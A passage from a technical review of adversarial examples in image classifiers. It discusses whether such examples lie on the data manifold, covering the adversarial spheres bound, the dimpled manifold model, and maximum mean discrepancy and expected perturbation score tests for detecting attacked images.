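Confining the attack to the manifold cut the number of errors by more than 90%. The sizes of changes to latent vectors and to pixels are not directly comparable, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of latent attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the table shows the one that caused the most errors.

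Many of the remaining errors were on curves that barely crossed themselves or nearly did, and people found these curves ambiguous too. The pixel attacks, by contrast, worked on nearly any curve, including those with large, obvious loops.

Training on noisy images helped almost as much as confining the attack. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the attack. They describe this as inflating the manifold so that the attacked images lie within it. This suggests that networks make errors near the manifold largely because they have had no training there. But the direction of the perturbation still mattered, because PGD did far more damage to the noise-trained network than random noise of the same length, although both kinds of image were equally probable under the noisy training distribution.

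Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that training with noise is much less effective on the real photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet also has far fewer images than Squiggles and less reliable labels. Even for Squiggles, doubling the width and height of the images made the noise-trained network slightly less robust to a change of the same size per pixel.

### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They required the original label to remain the most probable under the true data distribution, because otherwise an attack could succeed by turning a 5 into a real 6. For FONTS, they searched the settings of the drawing program. For EMNIST, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, they trained a generative model on each class and searched its latent space.

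They found on-manifold adversarial examples in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes tended to be meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The learned models are imperfect, so some of these images were probably slightly off the true manifold, and the faces were often unrealistic. FONTS does not have this problem because its manifold is exact.

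As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifier made fewer mistakes on clean test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore seem to be the same mistakes that a classifier makes on new clean images, except that an attacker has searched for them. The difference between the two kinds of attack is better evidence for the off-manifold view than the measured distances are, because it does not follow merely from the number of dimensions.

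More data may not always remove errors on the manifold, however. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known by its original title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to classify which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500-dimensional space. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

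They then ran PGD but moved the point back to its original sphere after each step, so that it stayed on the data manifold and its correct label did not change. This attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can get millions of random points right and still have errors close to all of them. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it separated the spheres perfectly only if every axis had a length between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, most of the axes had the wrong length. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of the wrong lengths largely cancel, but an attacker moves the point towards axes that are all too long or all too short, and the effects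 add up.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with some errors on the sphere must have errors near most points. If it labels a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions of the space and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The best arrangement packs all the errors into a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface comes close to most points.

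At 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with 500 dimensions the distance is at most about 0.10. At one error in 10 million points, Φ⁻¹(p) is 5.2 and the distance is at most about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore slightly more than doubles this maximum.

Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leads off the manifold. Photographs probably lie on a manifold of few dimensions in a space of thousands, which would make the bound much weaker. For a sphere with 30 dimensions and an accuracy of 99%, the bound would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.4, a large fraction of the radius. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors when they used fewer than 100 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

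Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used real images to argue that on-manifold attacks matter more than the off-manifold view implies. In one experiment, they approximated the manifold with the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. An attack restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 12%, compared with 22% for an attack restricted to the 500 directions of least variation.

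But the manifold probably has far fewer than 500 dimensions. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension near 26, the largest neighbour-based estimate by Pope and colleagues, at least 474 of the 500 directions lead off the manifold at any given image. The experiment shows that attackers don't need the directions in which images hardly vary, but not that the attacked images stayed on the manifold.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues searched the latent space of a generative model for attacks on ordinary classifiers and on classifiers adversarially trained with PGD. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under these attacks.

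| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel attack (PGD) | Latent attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For ordinary classifiers, this comparison supports that conclusion only on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. The latent attacks also had an advantage because they could make large changes to the pixels. The results for adversarial training are clearer. It gave good protection against pixel attacks but very little against latent ones, so a classifier that withstands small pixel changes can still fail on images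 from a generator.

### Why are wrong labels so close?

An adversarial example's position relative to the manifold does not explain why the classifier assigns a different label so near a clean image. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation based on how the decision boundary moves during training.

According to the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary lies almost on top of the data manifold. If the manifold is a flat sheet in the middle of a room, with cat and dog pictures scattered over it, the boundary is a second sheet that dips slightly below the first at each group of cats and rises slightly above it at each group of dogs. Everything above the boundary is labeled "cat", and everything below it is labeled "dog". One might have expected the boundary to be a wall that runs from floor to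 ceiling and winds between the cats and the dogs.

Training produces this shape in two phases. In the usually fast *clinging* phase, the boundary moves close to the manifold. In the *dimpling* phase, it develops shallow dents that put each training picture on the correct side. A network can learn shallow dents more easily than a winding boundary, and it can use the off-manifold directions freely because no training pictures lie there.

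If the dimpled manifold model is right, a classifier's decision boundary lies close to the data manifold, with shallow dents around the training images, so an attacker only has to move a cat picture a short distance off the manifold to change its predicted class. The perturbation looks like noise because it leads away from the manifold and not towards the dogs, which may be far away along it. Adversarial training makes the dents deeper. The shortest path across the boundary may then no longer be perpendicular to the manifold, so attacks on robust classifiers move partly along it and begin to look like the wrong class. The distance of adversarial examples from the manifold would therefore depend on which classifier the attacker targets.

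Shamir and colleagues tested the model on real images by training autoencoders and using the surface formed by the autoencoders' outputs as an approximate manifold. They split each adversarial perturbation into a part along this surface and a part away from it, and also ran attacks that could move only along it or only away from it. The shares of squared length in the table are calculated from their average length ratios.

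| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface and of the pixel space | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Squared length along the surface, random perturbation | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Squared length along the surface, adversarial perturbation | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Share of the adversarial effect due to the part along the surface | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an attack along the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
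| Length of an attack away from the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

In the last two rows, an attack confined to the surface must go about four to six times as far as an unrestricted one, while an attack that must leave the surface goes hardly any farther. Most of this follows from the number of dimensions, so it is weaker support for the off-manifold view than it seems. Adversarial perturbations are off the surface about as much as random ones are, and slightly less on MNIST and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 3.2% of the perturbation's squared length is along the surface. If the decision boundary is roughly flat near the image, an attack along the surface must therefore be 1/√0.032, or 5.6, times as long. The measured figure is 6.2. The same calculation gives 3.7 for MNIST and 5.5 for ImageNet, also close to what Shamir and colleagues measured.

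The measurements therefore fit the dimpled manifold model, but they also fit a nearby decision boundary with no special relation to the manifold. The approximation is also rough, since the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's outputs were on average 7.9 away from the original images, while a successful attack needed a change of only about 0.3.

Evidence for the two phases comes mainly from artificial data in two and three dimensions, where one can watch the boundary move close to the data and then form dimples. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary during training. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small at the start.

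Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain an odd result from 2019. Ilyas and others altered training images so that one network mislabelled them, then trained a second network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The second network still labelled many ordinary test images correctly. They concluded that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class that people don't notice. According to Shamir and colleagues, the altered images form a slightly shifted manifold, and the second network's boundary ends up in nearly the same place as the first's. They regard the two explanations as compatible.

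Salvatore and colleagues offered another explanation in 2026, based on the size of the region that a classifier assigns to each label. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for "cat" as all the images, natural or not, that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough.

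They measured its dimension with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for the natural images of a class it was about 10. An undefended ImageNet classifier gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

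A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point. For a region shaped like a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough. In one example with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. On this account, the "dog" region runs close to every cat picture, so a cat picture can be at risk whether or not it lies on the data manifold.

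The account predicts that robust classifiers have lower-dimensional regions, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above those of natural images. Samples from most regions looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

The correlation between high dimension and short distance is clear, but it is hard to say that one causes the other, or what the correlation means for the cause of adversarial examples, because the two are partly measurements of the same thing. Strictly speaking, every one of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, because a tiny change in any direction leaves a network's confidence almost unchanged. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, and random static is spread evenly to begin with. If an undefended network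 becomes confident after a very small change to the static, the samples are still mostly static, so the ratio has to be high.

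## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare two sets of images?

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of images using only samples from each set and a rule for scoring how similar two images are. Measuring how far an image is from the data manifold would instead require a description of the manifold, which nobody has for photographs. Zhang and colleagues used MMD to compare generated, clean and adversarial images, describing each image by scores from a diffusion model. Earlier researchers applied it to pixels and classifier features, and compared only clean and adversarial images.

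### Similarity within and between sets

A *kernel* k(x, y) is a function that scores the similarity of two images. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the images. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An image has a similarity of 1 with itself, and two images many bandwidths apart have a similarity close to 0.

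If two sets of images come from the same distribution, an image should on average be about as similar to images in the other set as to other images in its own. MMD measures the departure from this. For two distributions P and Q, Gretton (2018), in *The Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, gives the formula

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where E stands for the average, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds up the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

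In practice one has n images x₁, …, xₙ from P and n images y₁, …, yₙ from Q, and estimates the squared MMD as

1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/n² · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The two within-set sums leave out the terms where i = j, because an image's similarity to itself is always 1 and would make each set look more tightly grouped than it is. This makes the estimate unbiased, so its average over many samples equals the true value. A single estimate can be negative even though the true value is never below zero.

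A small example uses numbers in place of images, with the sets {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} and a bandwidth of 1. Numbers one apart have a similarity of 0.607, and numbers two apart 0.135, so the average similarity within each set is 0.449. The nine pairs with one number from each set have an average similarity of 0.101. The estimate is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.70. If both sets were {0, 1, 2}, the average similarity between them would be 0.633 and the estimate would be −0.37.

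### When is MMD zero?

MMD is also the distance between the average features of two sets. Suppose we describe each number x by a list of features φ(x). If the only feature is x itself, we are comparing the sets' means. This misses a difference in spread, but adding x² to the list reveals it. Gretton then compares a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak but the same mean and variance. Telling them apart requires features of higher order than x².

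A kernel's similarity score is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y). For the Gaussian kernel these vectors are infinitely long, but computing MMD doesn't require them because the formula uses only k. The average of φ over a distribution P is its *mean embedding* μ_P, and MMD is the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ between the mean embeddings of P and Q. Expanding the square of this distance gives the formula above.

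A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) gives this as the condition for MMD to be a metric, a true distance between distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the kernel k(x, y) = xy is not. Its only feature is x, so any two distributions with the same mean have an MMD of zero.

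Even with a characteristic kernel, a real difference may produce an extremely small MMD. If the bandwidth σ is very large compared with the distances between images, the squared MMD is roughly the squared distance between the two average images, divided by σ², and other differences contribute almost nothing. If the bandwidth is very small, the similarity between any two different images is nearly zero, and the MMD is uninformative unless the sets are enormous.

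If a network turns each image x into features g(x) and the kernel scores the similarity of g(x) and g(y), MMD compares the distributions of features instead of pixels, and it is zero whenever the feature distributions match. For example, if the only feature is average brightness, a set of cat photographs and a set of static images with the same distribution of average brightness would have an MMD of zero. A network can also turn a tiny difference in pixels into a large difference in features.

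### Telling a real difference from chance

Two samples from the same distribution almost never give an MMD estimate of exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large an estimate chance alone would produce. The usual method is a *permutation test*. The tester pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of the original sizes and computes MMD again. Shuffling removes any systematic difference between the sets, so repeating this many times shows how much the estimate varies by chance.

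The *p-value* is the proportion of splits, counting the original one, with an MMD at least as large as the original. As Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, explain, R random shuffles give

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large) / (R + 1).

If p is at most 0.05, the tester usually rejects the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. When that hypothesis is true and the samples are independent, the tester wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

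There are 20 ways to split the numbers 0 to 5 into two sets of three. Only the original split and the same split with the sets swapped reach 0.70, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. Although the two sets do not overlap, three numbers in each are too few to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects when the distributions really do differ. For large samples, Gretton's formula for the power is approximately

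Φ(√n · MMD² / s − r / (√n · s)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, s describes how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, and r/n is the value the estimate must exceed. Suppose the true squared MMD is 0.01, s is 0.1 and r is 2. With 100 images per set, the threshold is 0.02, twice the true value, and the power is about 16%. With 400 images per set it is 84%, and with 900 it is 99%.

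As n grows, the term containing MMD²/s dominates, so a good kernel makes this ratio large. Gretton gives an example that compares MNIST digits with digits generated by a GAN, using a false-alarm rate of 1%. A Gaussian kernel with one tuned bandwidth had a power of 0.57, meaning that the test failed to distinguish the generated digits from real ones 43% of the time. A kernel with a separately tuned bandwidth for each pixel had a power of 1.00, so the test practically never failed to distinguish them.

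A failure to reject is weak evidence that two sets are alike, since the kernel may be poor or the samples too small. Equivalence tests are better suited to showing that two distributions are close, because their null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds a stated size. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes such tests using MMD. Rejection in an ordinary MMD test also doesn't show that a difference is large, because a good test with enough samples will detect even a trivial one.

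### Gaussian kernels and adversarial images

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applies a Gaussian kernel directly to the pixels of MNIST digits. It compares the training images with sets of 1,000 images altered in various ways, using both MMD and the energy distance, a related measure that uses plain distances instead of a Gaussian kernel. The paper's MMD values have their own scale, so only comparisons between rows of the table are informative.

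| Alteration | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel changed | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels changed | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
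| Blurring | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 |

Most attacks increased MMD, but blurring and subsampling, which are not attacks, increased it more than any attack did. A large MMD therefore does not show that images are adversarial. The energy distance ranks the five attacks in the same order as MMD, but blurred and subsampled digits have a smaller energy distance from the training images than unaltered digits do. So whether a set of images counts as close to clean ones can depend on the measure.

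Grosse and colleagues then ran a statistical test 200 times for each attack and sample size, and called an attack confidently detected if all 200 runs rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution. Confident detection on MNIST took 10 images for the attack on a linear classifier, 50 for the fast gradient sign method and 100 for the saliency-map attack. Even 500 images were not enough for the attack on a decision tree. On a dataset of Android apps and a medical dataset, 50 examples or fewer sufficed for every attack they tested. Sets of clean data passed the test about 95% of the time, as expected.

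These attacks used large perturbations, however. The fast gradient sign method had a bound of 0.275, which is more than a quarter of the brightness range and nearly nine times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with adversarial images from a stronger attack that looks for small changes. The test found no significant difference between adversarial and clean images with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the whole test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

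Carlini and Wagner also found a reason to distrust positive results on MNIST. The pixels around the edge of a clean digit are nearly always exactly zero, but attacks tend to raise them slightly above zero. This difference explained why another detection method worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. It may also have helped MMD on MNIST, though they did not test that.

A rough calculation shows why a Gaussian kernel on pixels can barely distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones. Suppose two typical clean photographs are 20 apart and the bandwidth is also 20, so their similarity is 0.607. An attack at the usual bound moves one of them by at most 1.74, mostly at a right angle to the line between them. The squared distance rises from 400 to about 403, and the similarity falls by less than half a percent. If the perturbations pointed in random directions, the squared MMD between the clean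 and attacked sets would be only about 0.00001. With a few hundred images in each set, chance variation would probably be many times larger.

The two sets may still have different distributions. The perturbation is small compared with the differences between photographs, so a kernel that weights all pixel differences equally mostly measures those larger differences.

### A kernel that uses classifier features

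*Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five attacks and confirmed that the Gaussian test fails. It attributed the failure to the Gaussian kernel, dependence between adversarial images, and a lack of tuning, and introduced a new test to address all three.

Their kernel combines pixels with classifier features:

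k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · s(x, y) + c] · q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on features from a late layer of a classifier, q is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, and c is a number between 0 and 1. The late layer was chosen after a comparison of five layers of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, because clean and adversarial images differed most in the later layers.

Including q keeps the kernel characteristic. Multiplying out the formula gives c · q plus another valid kernel, and the squared MMD for a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs. The MMD with q alone is zero only for identical distributions, so the same is true of the MMD with the combined kernel. A kernel on the classifier features alone would miss any difference that the classifier discards.

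Gao and colleagues split each set in two. They used one part to tune the kernel, adjusting c and the two bandwidths to maximise the estimated ratio of squared MMD to its variability, and ran the test on the other part. The kernel can therefore adapt to whatever attack is present. But the resulting distances cannot be used to rank several sets, because a ranking requires the same kernel throughout and each pair of sets gets its own.

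They were concerned that a permutation test may raise too many false alarms if the images in a set are not independent, so they replaced shuffling with the *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights. Neighbouring images get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them when the procedure estimates how large an MMD could arise by chance.

The least convincing part of Gao and colleagues' diagnosis is that adversarial images depend on one another. If an attack applies one fixed rule to each image separately, independent clean images give independent adversarial ones. This holds even when two clean images are so close together that the same adversarial image is the worst case for both, which Gao and colleagues argue may happen. Dependence does arise if a set includes several attacked versions of the same photograph, and they tested such sets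 too.

The measured effect was also small. Gao and colleagues compared two sets of CIFAR-10 images, both attacked with the fast gradient sign method, so a valid test should have rejected about 5% of the time. The plain Gaussian test rejected 5.2% of the time, a Gaussian test with a tuned bandwidth 7.1%, and their own test 5.7%. False alarms therefore do not explain why the Gaussian test failed to detect attacks.

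They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (images of house numbers), and also used a larger Wide ResNet and the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step version (the basic iterative method), PGD, AutoAttack, the Carlini–Wagner attack and Square, which uses only the classifier's outputs. The perturbation bounds ranged from 6/255 to 20/255. In the main comparison, with sets of 500 images and a bound of 8/255, their test had the highest power of those they tried.

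For a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, they also give the average power over eight bounds from 8/255 to 22/255.

| Kernel | Basic iterative method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on pixels, not tuned | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Gaussian on pixels, tuned bandwidth | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Neural network trained on pixels | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
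| Pixels and classifier features (Gao and colleagues) | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that ignores the images and rejects at random has a power of 0.05. The untuned Gaussian test did about as badly, and tuning its bandwidth helped little. The tests with the two more flexible kernels detected nearly every attack.

The kernel based on a neural network is the most relevant to where adversarial images lie, because it did almost as well without using the attacked classifier's features. On SVHN, at least, clean and adversarial images differ in ways that can be detected without those features.

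Gao and colleagues checked their own kernel in a similar way, attacking a ResNet-18 and taking the features from a ResNet-34, then doing the reverse. The test still worked well, which they attribute to *transferability*, the tendency of adversarial images made for one classifier to mislead others. The features therefore need not come from the attacked classifier, but the two networks were trained on the same data and may share many weaknesses.

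### Smaller sets and smaller perturbations

Zhou and colleagues remeasured the power of Gao and colleagues' test with a smaller perturbation bound of 4/255 and far fewer images. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They also ran three newer MMD tests that combine several kernels and a test of their own, the *variance discrepancy*.

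| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| MMDAgg | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Variance discrepancy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance discrepancy compares only how widely each set is spread in the classifier's feature space. For a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the test statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. The test detected the attack every time with 10 images, so the features of adversarial images are evidently spread differently from those of clean ones.

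Zhou and colleagues conclude that MMD is insensitive to this difference in spread because it compares only mean embeddings. But a characteristic kernel's mean embedding does reflect spread, so MMD would detect the difference with enough images. With 10 images the signal is too weak, and a statistic that measures spread directly does much better.

However, an attacker who knows the statistic can reduce the difference. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to fool the classifier while keeping the variance discrepancy small. The test's power fell from 1.00 to 0.19 with 10 images, and was 0.61 with 50. The test did better when they combined the discrepancy with a measure of how much an image's features vary when random noise is added. With 10 images, the combined test had a power of 0.82 against an attack aimed at the combination.

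Detection also becomes much harder when only some of the images are adversarial. With 50 images, Gao and colleagues' test had a power of 0.83 when all were adversarial, 0.20 when 40% were, and 0.05 when 20% were, which equals the false-alarm rate.

The definition of MMD explains the steep fall. If a fraction a of a set comes from a different distribution and the rest are clean, the mean embedding moves only a times as far as it would if the whole set came from that distribution, so the squared MMD is a² times its full value. At 20%, it is 4% of its full value. Likewise, if 1% of generated images were far off the data manifold and the rest matched clean images perfectly, the squared MMD would be one ten-thousandth of its value for the bad images alone.

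Zhou and colleagues also stress that these tests check whether two distributions are equal, not whether any image is adversarial. A test can reject because of a harmless change, such as the use of a new camera, if that change alters what the statistic measures.

### Comparing a set with a single image

A defence usually has to judge one image at a time. The MMD formula still works if one of the distributions consists of a single image y. For a fixed reference set x₁, …, xₙ, treated as a complete distribution, it becomes

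MMD² = 1/n² · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(y, y) − 2/n · Σ k(xᵢ, y),

where the double sum now includes i = j. It depends only on the reference set, and for a Gaussian kernel k(y, y) is always 1. The squared MMD is therefore a constant minus twice

p(y) = 1/n · Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − y‖² / 2σ²).

Apart from a scaling factor, p(y) is a *kernel density estimate*, a standard way to estimate how densely data surround a point. Each reference image contributes a bell-shaped bump, and p(y) is the average height of the bumps at y. Ranking single images from lowest to highest MMD is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density.

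For the reference set {−1, 0, 1} and a bandwidth of 1, the average similarity over all nine ordered pairs is 0.633, so the constant is 1.633.

| y | Density p(y) | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.738 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.697 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.54 |

The number 3 is far from the set and gets by far the largest value, as it should. But 1 belongs to the set and still gets about three times the value of 0, because it is at the edge. Its value is also larger than that of 0.5, which is not in the set. Single-image MMD measures how typical an image is of the reference set, not how far it is from the nearest member or from a surface through the members.

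The difference is more serious if the data lie on a curve. Suppose the reference set is many points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The distance to the manifold is 0 on the circle and 1 at the centre. But with a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is about 0.53 for every point on the circle and only about 0.25 for the centre. A bandwidth of 0.2 gives the right order, with about 0.92 on the circle and 1.08 at the centre. However, a narrow bandwidth needs densely packed data, and image datasets are very sparse.

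If the reference set consists of photographs and the bandwidth is very wide, the image with the lowest MMD would be the pixel-by-pixel average of the set, which is too blurry to look like a real photograph.

Comparing whole sets partly avoids this problem because MMD then takes variety into account, which a score for a single image cannot do. A set containing only copies of 0 would still have a squared MMD of 0.16 from {−1, 0, 1}, and only a distribution with the same spread could bring that to zero.

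Feinman and colleagues detected adversarial images using a density that is essentially p(y), computed on classifier features and summed over the training images with the predicted label. When Carlini and Wagner tested it on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. By this measure, most adversarial images were more typical of their wrong label than the originals were of their correct one.

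## What did the direct comparison of generated, clean and adversarial images find?

Zhang and colleagues found that generated images were about as typical of a set of clean images as other clean images were, while adversarial images were clearly less typical. This is reasonable evidence that generated images lack the fine-scale alterations that attacks make. It is much weaker evidence that they lie on the data manifold, because the comparison used a representation of images that is very sensitive to small pixel changes but may be barely affected by a generator's mistakes.

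### The comparison

Zhang and colleagues computed the MMD between a reference set of 500 clean images and each of 1,500 other images: 500 clean, 500 adversarial and 500 generated. A low MMD means that the image is typical of the reference set.

The adversarial images came from PGD with a bound of 4/255, half the usual bound for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues combined PGD with *expectation over transformation*, which averages the gradient over several runs to counter defences that behave randomly. The generated images came from a consistency model on CIFAR-10 and a diffusion model called Guided Diffusion on ImageNet. An appendix adds two generators, a diffusion model called Improved Diffusion on CIFAR-10 and a GAN called ProGAN on ImageNet. It also adds four attacks on CIFAR-10 only: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

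The distances of generated images overlapped with those of clean images, while the distances of adversarial images formed a separate group at higher values. The evidence consists entirely of histograms. Zhang and colleagues call the distances of generated images "comparable" to those of clean ones and "significantly smaller" than those of adversarial ones, but neither the original nor the revised version of their paper gives an average, a measure of overlap or a p-value. The instructions they published with their code cover the attacks and the purification but not this comparison.

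The lack of a statistical test matters more for the generated images than for the adversarial ones, which are clearly separated from the clean images, because two histograms can overlap and still differ. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would compare the share of images below each MMD value in the two groups and use the largest difference. With 500 images in each group, a difference of about 8.6 percentage points would be significant at the 5% level. A sample of this size could still miss rare failures. Even if none of the 500 generated images were abnormal, up to about 0.6% of the generator's output could be, at 95% confidence.

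Because each image gets its own value, a generator that produced only frogs could also do well if its frogs were typical enough.

### How the expected perturbation score works

Zhang and colleagues compared the images by their *expected perturbation score* (EPS), a list of numbers computed for each image with a diffusion model, rather than by pixels or classifier features. Several of them had introduced EPS a year earlier to detect attacks, in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

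A diffusion model's score, the direction in which probability rises fastest, depends on the noise level t, because noise changes which images are probable. If p_t is the distribution of natural images after adding noise of level t, the EPS of an image x is

S(x) = E[∇ₓ log p_t(x)], with t drawn evenly between 0 and T.

The method adds noise to the image at each level up to T, estimates the score of each noisy copy with a trained diffusion model, and averages the estimates. The result has as many numbers as the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

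Averaging over noise levels makes the method less dependent on the choice of level. In one CIFAR-10 test, using the length of the score at level 5 ranked a random attacked image as more unusual than a random clean one 99% of the time, but using level 100 did so only 62% of the time. The full method, which compares EPS values using MMD, did so more than 99.8% of the time whether it averaged over 20 or 100 levels.

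In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used only the lowest noise levels, the first 20 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. Under the standard noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels at step 20 and 22 at step 50. This obscures fine texture but leaves shapes easy to recognise. EPS at these levels therefore mostly reflects fine detail, and an image of a frog with five legs but realistic skin might have a nearly normal EPS.

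To explain why attacks change EPS, they worked out a simple case in which natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σₓ in every direction. A perturbation ε then shifts the average EPS by an amount whose size is the average, over the noise levels, of

ε / (γ_t² σₓ² + σ_t²).

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the added noise, and γ_t is the factor by which the process shrinks the image before adding noise. This factor is close to 1 at low noise levels.

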